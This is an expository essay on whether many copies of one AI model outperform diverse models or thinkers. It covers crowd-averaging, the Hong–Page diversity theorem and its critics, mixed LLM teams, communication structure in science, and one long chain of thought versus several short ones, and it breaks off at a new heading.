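Copies of an AI model start with the same personal bias, so averaging their estimates removes only the noise. To the extent that two copies still share that bias, asking both is like asking one mind twice. If the ratio of personal bias to noise were the same for AI models as in the casino, a million copies of one model would be worth one and a half different models.

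A second copy has one advantage over a person's second guess, because it hasn't seen the first answer and can't stay too close to it. But a single model can get the same benefit by answering again in a new conversation, so the second copy only saves calendar time. Copies that have read different documents or use different methods may no longer share all of their bias, and averaging their answers would then remove some of it.

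Repeated answers are less useful when they hardly vary. In an experiment reported in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Without training, they gained from averaging their own guesses. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, they became much more accurate, and their guesses were so similar that averaging their own no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. A skilled AI model that gives nearly the same answer every time would likewise gain very little from a second copy.

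Language models' answers have enough random variation for asking the same question repeatedly to help. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave eight estimation problems to three models from different companies, using 960 prompts in all. Combining answers reduced error, whether the answers came from one model or all three.

Different models can still share a large bias. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 14 photographs of a jar and asked how many disks it contained. The average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.230 for a single model and 0.195 for the average of three different ones. If the models had shared no bias and their errors had been independent, averaging three would have cut the error by two-thirds, to about 0.077. The much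 smaller reduction implies that roughly three-quarters of a single model's squared error was common to all three.

When the three models exchanged short messages and agreed on a number, the error fell further, to 0.164. Groups of clones of one model did not benefit from discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the models have to differ for discussion to work, at least on judgements like these. Differences may not matter as much in solving problems.

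### Working it out instead of guessing again

In all of the experiments with people, the alternative to asking a second person was asking the same person to guess again. Nobody used the extra time to measure the jar, calculate its volume and divide by the size of a bean. Guessing again is different from reasoning for longer, so the results don't show whether two people who think for an hour each would do better than one who thinks for two hours.

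Under the three-part split, two people with no shared bias halve the expected squared error, so one person does better only if the second hour of thinking more than halves it. In the example with σ² = 1 and τ² = 2, the error has to fall from 3 to below 1.5. If the noise stays the same, the variance of personal bias has to fall from 2 to below 0.5. Vul and Pashler's participants did not halve their error, since their second guesses were worse than their first. The casino players' second guesses were better, but their squared error was only 4% to 13% lower.

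A shared bias makes it easier for one person to match a crowd, because more thought can reduce the bias but averaging more people's guesses can't. Suppose everyone's guesses are 2 units too low on average, so that μ² = 4. One guess then has an expected squared error of 7, the average of two people's guesses has 5.5, and the average of a crowd of any size has at least 4. If one person realises that some of the beans are hidden and corrects for half of the shared bias, μ² falls to 1 and their expected squared error falls to 4, the same as for an infinitely large crowd that hasn't noticed the hidden beans.

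## Do differences between thinkers matter more than their number or ability?

Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Niels Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins, even though the hundred could do fifty times as much thinking in the same calendar time. This assumes that more thinking of the same kind would not have been enough. There is some historical reason to believe this, since Einstein helped found quantum theory but never accepted that chance is fundamental to it, while Bohr did.

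Suppose there is a 40% chance that a problem lies in Einstein's blind spot, in which case neither he nor any copy of him can solve it. There is also a 40% chance, independent of the first, that it lies in Bohr's. Anyone whose blind spot doesn't cover the problem has an independent chance of either 50% or 90% of solving it in the time available.

| Team | Success if each has a 50% chance | Success if each has a 90% chance |
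|---|---|---|
| Two Einsteins | 45% | 59% |
| Three Einsteins | 53% | 60% |
| A hundred Einsteins | 60% | 60% |
| Einstein and Bohr | 51% | 79% |

Three Einsteins do slightly better than Einstein and Bohr when the chance is 50%, but even a hundred Einsteins do much worse than the pair when it is 90%. Trammell's suggestion is therefore most plausible for problems that people have had plenty of time to solve, because those who still fail probably have a blind spot.

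For the pair to do better, Bohr also has to be reasonably able. If his chance were 10% and Einstein's 90%, the pair would succeed 57% of the time, slightly less often than a hundred Einsteins. The hundred also have to share the same blind spot throughout, even though copies diverge as they work.

### Ten searchers on a circle

Hong and Page (2004) present the best-known model of how different thinkers help each other in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the model, 2,000 possible solutions, such as engine designs, are arranged in a circle. Each design has a random value between 0 and 100, unrelated to the values of its neighbours. The searchers want the design with the highest value, but each searcher can look at only a few designs at a time.

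A searcher's method is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). A searcher with this list looks one step clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. They then look four steps ahead, then 11, then one again, and stop when none of the three finds a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such methods. A searcher's ability is the average value they end up with from all 2,000 starting points.

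The members of a team take turns searching. When one gets stuck, the next starts from that point and uses a different method. After everyone has had a turn, the first tries again. The team stops only at a point where all its members are stuck.

In one typical run, Hong and Page compared the ten best searchers with ten picked at random. The first row of the table below follows from the model's rules, because a copy of a stuck searcher is stuck at the same point.

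| Team of ten | Average score alone | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best searcher | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| The ten best searchers | 87.1 | 93.2 |
| Ten random searchers | 85.6 | 94.7 |

Over 50 runs, the random teams averaged 94.5 and the teams of the best searchers averaged 92.6. Hong and Page attribute the gap to the best searchers using similar methods and getting stuck in the same places. The gap was smaller for teams of 20 (94.7 against 93.8) because a longer list of top performers contains more variety.

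Most of the benefit comes from having any differences at all. Replacing nine copies with nine other top searchers adds about six points, and replacing top searchers with random ones adds only 1.5 more. The random team also gives up very little ability, since even the worst of the 1,320 searchers scored 84.3. In a field where the best people are many times better than the average, choosing at random would sacrifice far more ability.

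Only one member of the relay works at a time, so a single searcher who knew all ten methods could use them in turn and get the same score in the same time. Hong and Page leave learning out of their model, but they note that people who could learn would have a reason to acquire varied methods. Their result concerns the value of having several methods, and a second mind is necessary only if one mind can't use them all. The scores also don't account for how long the search takes, so they aren't a comparison of teams that have spent the same number of mind-hours.

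### What the theorem says

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Let V(x) be the value of a solution x, and let x* be the best solution. A solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x and stops at φ(x). The theorem makes four assumptions:

- A solver never makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver again changes nothing, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- No solver reaches x* from every starting point.
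- At every solution except x*, at least one solver can move on.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

In the theorem, solvers are drawn at random, and the same one can be drawn more than once. With probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ from another N draws.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. The table lists where each solver stops.

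| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

A partner's value depends on whether it can make progress where the other solver can't. Solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75, and the other two average 0.69. Starting from A, Solver 1 gets stuck at B, and so would a million copies of it. But Solver 2 can go from B to C, and Solver 1 can then go from C to D. Together they always find the best solution. Solver 3 is as able as Solver 2 but adds nothing to Solver 1, because both get stuck at B.

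Solvers 2 and 3 get from A to C together, and their average score of 0.81 is higher than Solver 1's. On average scores, this contradicts Romaniega's claim that no group without Solver 1 could outperform it in this example.

### The mathematicians' objections

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving, and a team may never reach the best solution. Adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem.

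Her more serious objection is that the repaired theorem shows very little. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, and we throw the die 50 times to pick a random team. The team will almost certainly contain all six solvers, so by assumption it always finds the best solution. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver, which by assumption are no better than one copy and sometimes fail. The theorem therefore compares a team of all the solvers with a single member of that team.

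Hong and Page use the example of a company choosing between its 20 highest-scoring applicants and 20 random ones, but that company faces a different question. Romaniega adds that Page presents the similarity of the top performers as a discovery when it is built into the set-up. Hong and Page had said in the original paper that the top performers are identical as a side effect of the simple version, which has finitely many solutions, and that they are only similar in a more general version.

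Both critics object to Hong and Page's assumption that copies of a thinker are useless. Thompson says that ten copies of a program told to paint a house might paint the same wall ten times, but ten people wouldn't. Romaniega says that a second Einstein could carry on where the first stopped, or the two could divide the work. He also imagines a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, the extra copies wouldn't help.

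*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running a single OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent at the same speed. So many copies of one model can do much more in a given calendar time than one copy can. Nobody has tried the same problem with one agent for a century or with a mixture of models, so this result doesn't show whether a more varied team would have needed fewer mind-hours.

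Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In it, a team with limited variety beats a team with as much variety as possible and slightly less ability. The winning team's members never make a solution worse, while disagreements can halt the other team's work. He doesn't claim that this theorem applies to society either, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

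### Randomness or variety?

The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem and, as Thompson shows, usually breaks the theorem's assumptions. If methods can use numbers up to 20, everybody gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest is within the next 20 steps, which is true only about 1% of the time.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles. Nine randomly chosen searchers beat the nine best on 97.6% of the circles, with an average score of 94.8 to 92.5.

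Thompson also reproduced the result, but she attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. She built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them scored below the median of 200 random teams.

However, their measure compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though both searchers look the same distances ahead. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many different numbers a team's members have between them. Teams they built to cover as many numbers as possible did significantly better than random teams, which is hard to explain if randomness is what matters. Singer defends the same conclusion in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). Another reply to Thompson, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of her mathematical criticisms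 but grants that her discussion of randomness is valuable.

### When the best searchers win

On Hong and Page's random circles, a searcher who does well on one problem is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. In one of Grim and colleagues' runs, all nine of the best methods included the numbers 4 and 12, but in the next run none did. They suggest that the "best" searchers are the luckiest ones, unlike an expert on this year's cars, who should also be good at judging next year's.

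To model real expertise, they gave neighbouring solutions similar values. They assigned random values only to points a few steps apart and joined these with straight lines, which gave the circle slopes a searcher could climb. Success then carried over from one problem to another. Nearly all the best methods included a step of 1, which is good for climbing a slope, and most included a step of 12, the longest, which can cross a valley.

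Teams of the best searchers did better than random teams once the random values were more than about four steps apart on average. The lead was tiny, at 0.760 against 0.756 when the spacing was six. Random teams did better again when the methods could use a wider range of numbers, up to roughly three times the spacing. With more methods to choose from, the top searchers' similar lists leave more methods untried.

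Variety also mattered less in small teams. Grim and colleagues tested teams of three, six and nine, and the top searchers did better relative to random ones as the teams got smaller. They didn't test pairs, but the trend suggests that ability should matter more when choosing a single partner than when assembling a large team.

Other researchers doubt that the model can settle such questions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Evidence from people is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, one team of researchers found that varied groups could beat more able ones at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but found no such effect when the same people worked on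 an abstract statistical problem. One possible reason is that errors in reasoning usually don't cancel out the way errors in estimates can.

### A vote on every move

In *Multi-agent Team Formation* (2013), Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe tested whether a varied team of weaker programs could beat a uniform team of strong ones at the board game Go. Each team played whichever move got the most votes from its members. The uniform team consisted of copies of the strongest program, each started with different random numbers so that they didn't always agree. The copies played better together than one did alone, but a team of different programs played better still, even though most of its members were weaker.

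An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a game has three equally common kinds of position, and each position has one good move and one bad one. The strongest program picks the good move 90% of the time in two kinds of position and 30% of the time in the third, or 70% overall. Two weaker programs each pick it 85% of the time in two kinds and 25% of the time in the other, or 65% overall. Each of the three programs is weak at a different kind of position, and within each kind their votes are independent.

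| Team | Good moves |
|---|---|
| Strongest program alone | 70% |
| Three copies of it | 72% |
| A million copies of it | 67% |
| Strongest program and the two weaker ones | 81% |

When copies of a program vote on a move, a million can do worse than one. The vote almost always goes to the move each copy picks most often, whether right or wrong, so it removes lucky successes along with unlucky mistakes. If the programs could recognise the good move as soon as one of them found it, as people recognise the right key when the lock opens, a million copies would almost never miss it.

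Marcolino and colleagues proved that a varied team can outperform a uniform one only if some member is more likely than the strongest program to play the best move in at least one kind of position. A program that is worse in every position can't help, however differently it plays. They also showed that a varied team should settle tied votes in favour of its strongest member.

### Mixed teams of language models

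Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results. In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into one. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), the method's inventors reported in 2024 that mixing models from different families gave better answers than any single model. In 2025 Li and colleagues replaced the mixture with repeated answers from the best model alone, which scored 6.6% higher on a test of chat answers and 3.8% higher on average on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

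*When Agents Disagree* traces the conflict to how a team turns several answers into one. Suppose a uniform team gives three answers from the best model, each worth 70 points, while a mixed team's answers are worth 65 on average and its best is worth 75. Picking at random from the mixed team's answers gives 65 on average, and always picking the best gives 75. A judge halfway between these gets 70, the same as the uniform team. The judge's skill hardly matters with a uniform team, because the answers are about equally good.

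In the paper's experiments, having a judge pick one answer beat blending the answers on all 42 tasks. The blended answers lost to those of a single model from the team more than 80% of the time. Blending can make a good answer worse by mixing in weaker ones.

Other tests favour variety. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) gave formal logic problems to teams of two to 16 agents, which either voted or debated. Teams that mixed three models did better than teams of the same size that used only the best single model, even when the agents in the single-model teams had different instructions. Beyond a moderate size, single-model teams often gained little from extra members or became less reliable, while mixed teams kept improving.

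*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated how much variety a team can have. Teams of 3 to 30 agents debated 200 questions from each of three tests. The paper used the correlation between the agents' answers to calculate a team's effective size, which is the number of independent agents it is equivalent to. As a team grows, its effective size approaches a ceiling.

| Test | Ceiling with one model family | Ceiling with three families |
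|---|---|---|
| Hard general-knowledge questions | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| School mathematics with awkward numbers | 1.74 | 2.85 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.24 | 1.80 |

By this measure, an unlimited number of debaters from one family can be worth less than one and a quarter independent ones. The casino players' repeated guesses had a similar limit. Mixing three families raises the debaters' limit by 45% to 64%, but it stays below three independent debaters on every test. These figures measure independence rather than usefulness, so a model that makes many unusual mistakes would still count as independent.

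Differences can also make it harder to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) had teams of three models play a game as a warrior, a forager and a miner. It compared six mixed teams with the average result of uniform teams, each made up of three copies of one of the same models. All six mixed teams did worse on tasks that needed coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most did better on the basic tasks. Five of the six had total scores within 0.8 points of the uniform teams' average.

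Copies may find it easier to predict what their teammates will do. Roles also mattered. One team combined Google's Gemini with two smaller Google models, and making Gemini the miner brought the team's score to 8.6, still below the 11.9 for uniform teams. Most of the mixed teams played only ten games, so the small differences in total score could easily be due to chance.

### Do differences survive conversation?

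In the debates that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studied, models from different families still agreed less than models from the same family after the last round, so some of their differences had survived the discussion. But if a team's strength lies in its differences, its members might do better not to talk at all. Crooked Timber's *Collective Wisdom* (2011) points out that, by this reasoning, science would progress faster if scientists never collaborated or read each other's papers, which is hard to take seriously.

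Sharing results can prevent duplication like that among the isolated AI research agents, and it lets everyone build on the best result so far. But everyone may then abandon their own approach for the one that looks best at the moment.

Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, but the first trial has a 30% chance of suggesting it's worse, and everyone who reads such a result gives up on the treatment. If all researchers read the same journal, they abandon the treatment 30% of the time. If they form two groups that each run a first trial and don't read each other's results, both groups abandon it only 9% of the time. The groups have to compare results eventually, or one may keep using the worse treatment.

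In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists choosing between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, although nobody knows that yet. Each scientist uses whichever method they think is better, and updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone comes to believe that the new method is worse, nobody tries it again, and the mistake is permanent. Scientists arranged in a ring, where each hears from only two others, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all heard from each other, but they took longer.

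Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Decades later, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they do. Zollman found that stubbornness, like limited contact, can protect a community, because scientists with strong opinions keep testing an idea after a bad result. But scientists who are both stubborn and isolated may take far too long to agree.

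The advantage of limited contact also depends on how hard the problem is. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) showed that it appears mainly when the two methods are almost equally good, each test is small and there are few scientists. With larger tests or a clearer difference between the methods, early results seldom mislead anyone, and a community in which everyone shares everything is about as reliable as one with limited contact and much faster.

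David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar trade-off in a simulation of people improving a design. Each design consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several others. In each round, a searcher copied a better design if they could see one, and otherwise tried changing one choice in their own. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's designs were ahead at first, but their members soon all had the same design, which no single change could improve. Groups in which each searcher saw only a few others improved more slowly and ended with better designs. The best arrangement therefore depends on the deadline. It also depends on the problem, because if the choices don't affect each other, small changes always lead to the best design eventually, and copying only saves time.

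Real groups don't always behave like the simulation. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a hidden map for the most valuable spot, and the groups in which information spread fastest did best. In a later experiment, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People who always saw each other's routes had better results on average than people who worked alone, but their groups found the best route less often. People who saw each other's routes only occasionally did about as well on average as those who always saw them, and their groups found the best route about as often as groups whose members worked alone.

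*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that such breaks are one of many ways to improve a group's final answer. Anything that keeps the group's ideas different for a while before it agrees can help, though the group usually takes longer to finish.

Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared the two extremes. In a chain, people worked one after another, each starting from the previous person's solution. In an independent group, everyone started from scratch and the group kept the best result. In both simulations and an experiment with people, chains did better on smooth problems, where small improvements add up, and when each person could change only a little. Independent groups also did better in both settings on rugged problems full of dead ends, and when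 individuals were skilled enough to search widely by themselves.

Such a chain has an advantage over one person working for the same total time because its members differ from each other. It also has a disadvantage, because each newcomer has to understand someone else's solution. Hong and Page expected this to be hardest for people who picture the problem in different ways. They suggested that firms could hire people who picture problems alike but search for solutions differently. Copies of one AI model assigned different methods would come close to that, although they would still share any blind spot that comes from their shared picture of the problem.

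## Do language models do better with one long chain of thought or several short ones?

Nobody can compare two copies of a scientist with one scientist who has twice as long, but experimenters can make almost exactly that comparison with a language model. They can give it 16,000 tokens to reason about a problem in one long chain, then give it the same problem with those tokens divided among several chains. Every chain starts with the same knowledge and no memory of the others, and a computer can repeat the comparison on hundreds of problems.

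Comparing one long chain with several short ones at equal token counts is not perfectly fair, because the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computing. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Me Think!* that the computing a model needs grows with the square of the length of its text, so a token takes more computing in a long chain than in a short one. Choosing between the answers from several chains may also take computing that the token count does not include.

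### Ways to spend a token budget

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The simplest way to use more tokens is to make this chain longer. Some models have a setting for reasoning effort. With others, the experimenter replaces the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", and the model continues.

In self-refinement, the model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then writes a new answer using the critique. It can repeat this as often as the budget allows. In a method called reasoning cache, the model summarises its last answer and tries the question again with the summary as context. This avoids the limit on how much text a model can read at once, which a single chain would eventually reach.

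The parallel methods run the model on the same question several times in separate conversations. A majority vote returns the most common final answer. In best-of-N, a judge, often another model, scores all N answers and picks the one with the highest score.

Recursive self-aggregation combines the two approaches. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the model first writes 12 separate answers. In each later round it writes 12 new ones, each after reading three answers picked at random from the previous round. After five rounds, or 60 answers in total, the system returns one of the last 12 at random.

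### Finding the right answer and choosing it

Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. Accuracy is the share on which the chosen answer is right. The two are the same when a correct attempt can be reliably recognized, as with a combination lock or a proof that a program can check. On other problems, coverage can be much higher than accuracy.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. On any one attempt, it has a 60% chance of getting the first question right and a 30% chance of getting the second right. A majority vote across its attempts decides each final answer.

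| Separate attempts | 60% question: some attempt is right | 60% question: the vote is right | 30% question: some attempt is right | 30% question: the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 75% | 98% | 8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

More attempts raise coverage on both questions, but they make the vote on the 30% question worse.

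Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, had four small models answer each question up to 128 times. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy rose towards 100% on some questions and fell towards zero on others. On many it was 100% or zero from the start, so extra attempts made no difference. In 78 of the 84 combinations they tested of model, question set and way of choosing an answer, the average question needed at most half the number of attempts that gave the best overall score.

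They then trained a small program to predict, before the model starts writing, how many attempts it should make at a question. This cut running time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%, so many of the extra attempts had added almost nothing to accuracy.

### Forty short chains against one stretched chain

Early evidence favoured separate attempts. As Rance and colleagues recount, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models often gained nothing from revising their own reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers, so results from 2024 are weak evidence of what a long chain can do now.

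Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argued for parallel thinking in models with this kind of reasoning. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on three sets of mathematics problems. For the serial method, they inserted "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. For the parallel method, they used the same number of tokens to generate separate chains and took a majority vote on their answers.

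| Arrangement | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of normal length | 385 | 82% |
| One chain, extended a little | 1,100 | 87% |
| One chain, extended as far as possible | 16,000 | 70% |
| Separate chains and a vote | 16,000 | 92% |

The budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for about 41 chains of normal length. The vote did better than the single chain did at its best, but used nearly 15 times as many tokens.

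Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra thinking mostly makes the answers more random. In their model, answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², centred at a distance d from the best answer. Each answer earns credit for closeness along another bell curve, with variance r². The average credit is then proportional to

e^(−d²/(2(r² + σ²))) / √(r² + σ²).

As σ² grows, more answers land near the target by luck, so the numerator rises. But the answers also spread out in every other direction, so the square root grows too. The average credit is highest when r² + σ² = d². If d is 2 and r is 1, it more than doubles as σ² rises from 0 to 3, and falls as σ² rises further.

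On school mathematics, the answers became more random as the average chain grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. Their entropy, a measure of how much they vary, rose from 0.23 to 2.79. This fits the later fall in accuracy, but it fits the early rise less well, because when a model is already right 82% of the time, random changes are more likely to spoil a correct answer than fix a wrong one. Some of the early improvement probably came from correcting real mistakes.

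The experiment is also a poor test of what a long chain can do when a problem needs one. It adds "Wait" just when the model has finished, without giving it any new information or suggestions. A model made to continue long after it has finished may well abandon a right answer, but that doesn't mean that many short chains could solve a problem that needs one long chain. Ghosal and colleagues also say that they lacked the resources to test larger models, such as ones with 32 or 70 billion parameters.

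### Long sums and long paths

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that are easy but long. Models were given a dictionary in which each word stood for a number between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose values they had to add up. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, which falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps if p is 99%, and 693 if p is 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore let a model complete many more steps.

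Sinha and colleagues found that when models had to answer immediately, even the largest couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. The researchers then had a 12-billion-parameter model generate many immediate answers, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought. A vote among these answers was only slightly more accurate than a single immediate answer, and much less accurate than the chain of thought.

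This comparison is unfair because none of the voters could write down any working. The copies also weren't allowed to divide the task, although two copies could each add up half of a list. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition can in theory be done in parallel, so they also asked models to multiply a series of 2-by-2 matrices, which is harder to do in a few steps. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. But two copies could divide that task as well, because (AB)(CD) gives the same result as multiplying from left to right. The experiments show that writing out the steps works far better than answering without them, but they don't compare one long chain with two chains of half the length.

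In a long line of work, early mistakes can also lead to more mistakes later. When Sinha and colleagues filled a model's record of its earlier steps with wrong totals, it made more mistakes in later steps, even if it had more than 200 billion parameters. A fresh copy would not have seen the earlier mistakes, and hiding most of the record from the model also helped. Models trained to reason before each answer did not have this problem.

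Mirtaheri and colleagues come much closer to comparing two short chains with one long one. Their problem has two separate paths, each 100 links long. A point s lies at one end of one path, and the model must work out which of two other end points, t₁ or t₂, is on the same path. It is given only a jumbled list of the links. Assuming that each reasoning step can look up the neighbours of one point, the researchers prove that 99 look-ups are always enough to find the answer, while any method that uses 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time.

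One chain with 99 look-ups therefore always succeeds, while two separate chains with 49 each do no better than a coin toss. The two chains fail because they work separately. About 50 look-ups each would be enough for two parallel chains if one followed the path from s, the other followed the path from t₁, and they combined their results.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that one long chain can be worth "exponentially many short ones", comes from more complicated mazes. At each junction, a model has to choose between a short route, a longer one and routes that lead nowhere useful. If it writes only one direct route, it has to guess at every junction. In a maze with d stages, the chance of guessing the shortest route is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 768 for five stages. The model would then need about 1,770 separate guesses for a 90% chance of getting at least one right, and each further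 stage multiplies that number by about four.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on such mazes. One learned from examples of exploring a route, backing out of dead ends and carrying on, and it solved every five-stage maze in the test. Another learned only from examples of shortest routes and solved none with a single chain of thought.

They also prove a more general result, under a widely held assumption about which problems have shallow circuits. A model with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem of this kind with one chain whose length grows no faster than a power of the maze's size. If each chain has a fixed length, a vote among the chains doesn't reliably beat guessing unless the number of chains grows faster than any power of the maze's size.

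Three models with 32 billion parameters behaved in roughly the same way on a small maze. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing how they would approach the problem. Extra chains hardly helped until each chain was longer than that. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, adding more of them can be a better use of tokens than making them longer. A chain's first 1,000 tokens are like the weeks of learning in the hazard-rate examples, since every separate attempt has to repeat them.

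### Four revisions or ten fresh attempts

Serial work has a different advantage when a first attempt is partly right, because the model can fix the faults and keep the rest. Suppose a picture has to meet five requirements, and a model has an independent 60% chance of meeting each one. A single picture meets all five 8% of the time, and at least one of ten separate pictures does 55% of the time. Suppose the model instead makes one picture and revises it three times. If each revision has a 60% chance of fixing each remaining fault and never introduces a new one, the final version meets all five 88% of the time.

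*UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using a model that can read text and create images. In the serial method, the model made a picture, compared it with the instructions, planned a correction and edited the picture. In the parallel method, it made separate pictures and a scoring program chose one. On a test of following instructions, four pictures in sequence scored as well as ten separate ones. With ten pictures each, the serial method scored about 5% higher on that test and 34% higher on a set of visual puzzles, although the model still solved only 11.5% of the puzzles.

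Chen and colleagues measured the budget by the number of pictures made, because making them takes most of the time, and didn't count the checking and choosing. They had also trained the model on about 12,000 sequences of pictures and corrections. Without that training, its pictures soon got worse as the edits piled up, and it often failed to detect their flaws. The parallel method may also have selected poorly, because its scoring program predicted which pictures people would prefer rather than checking whether the pictures followed the instructions.

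### How a line of thought gets stuck

The example with five requirements assumes that a model keeps finding things to fix. Rance and colleagues examined how often serial methods stop finding anything new. They call whatever a method carries forward from one round to the next a state. In self-refinement the state is the latest answer, and in recursive self-aggregation it is all 12 current answers. An attractor is a set of states that a method tends to fall into and then seldom leaves. A set A counts as one if it meets three conditions:

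- From any state in A, the chance that the next state lies outside A is less than ε₀.
- A lies within a larger set of states, and from any of these the method will be in A after some number of rounds with a probability above 1 − ε₁.
- No smaller set within A is itself an attractor.

Rance and colleagues set ε₀ and ε₁ to 0.1, so a method that has entered an attractor has at least a 90% chance of staying there in the next round.

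Two answers can use different words for the same idea, so the researchers had a model summarise each answer in four sentences. A program then grouped similar summaries and counted how often a method moved from one group to another. To check the results, they generated new next steps from states inside attractors. Between 92% and 100% of these stayed inside, depending on the method, model and questions. "Trapped" is slightly too strong a word, because if 96% stay in each round, a run has an even chance of leaving within 17 rounds, though it may soon return.

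The study tested three serial methods with three models on three sets of questions, giving 27 combinations. The methods were self-refinement, reasoning cache and recursive self-aggregation. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. The questions were 400 olympiad problems, 39 harder mathematics problems and 100 puzzles about games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four states. The figure ranged from 23% to 89% and was generally highest for recursive self-aggregation. Runs solved hardly any new problems after entering an attractor.

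Getting stuck on an answer does no harm if the answer is right. One olympiad problem asks how many diagonals of a 1,001-sided polygon are needed to guarantee that their total length is at least that of the remaining diagonals. One run gave the correct answer, 499,000, at first and kept repeating it. Another run made errors in its first three answers and corrected some of them, but from the fourth answer on it stuck to a false argument that the worst case is a regular polygon.

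Rance and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained a right one, so at least 7.7% of attractors had kept a model from a right answer it could have reached. About three-quarters of runs ended in an attractor, so escaping the bad ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

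### Passing the problem to a different model

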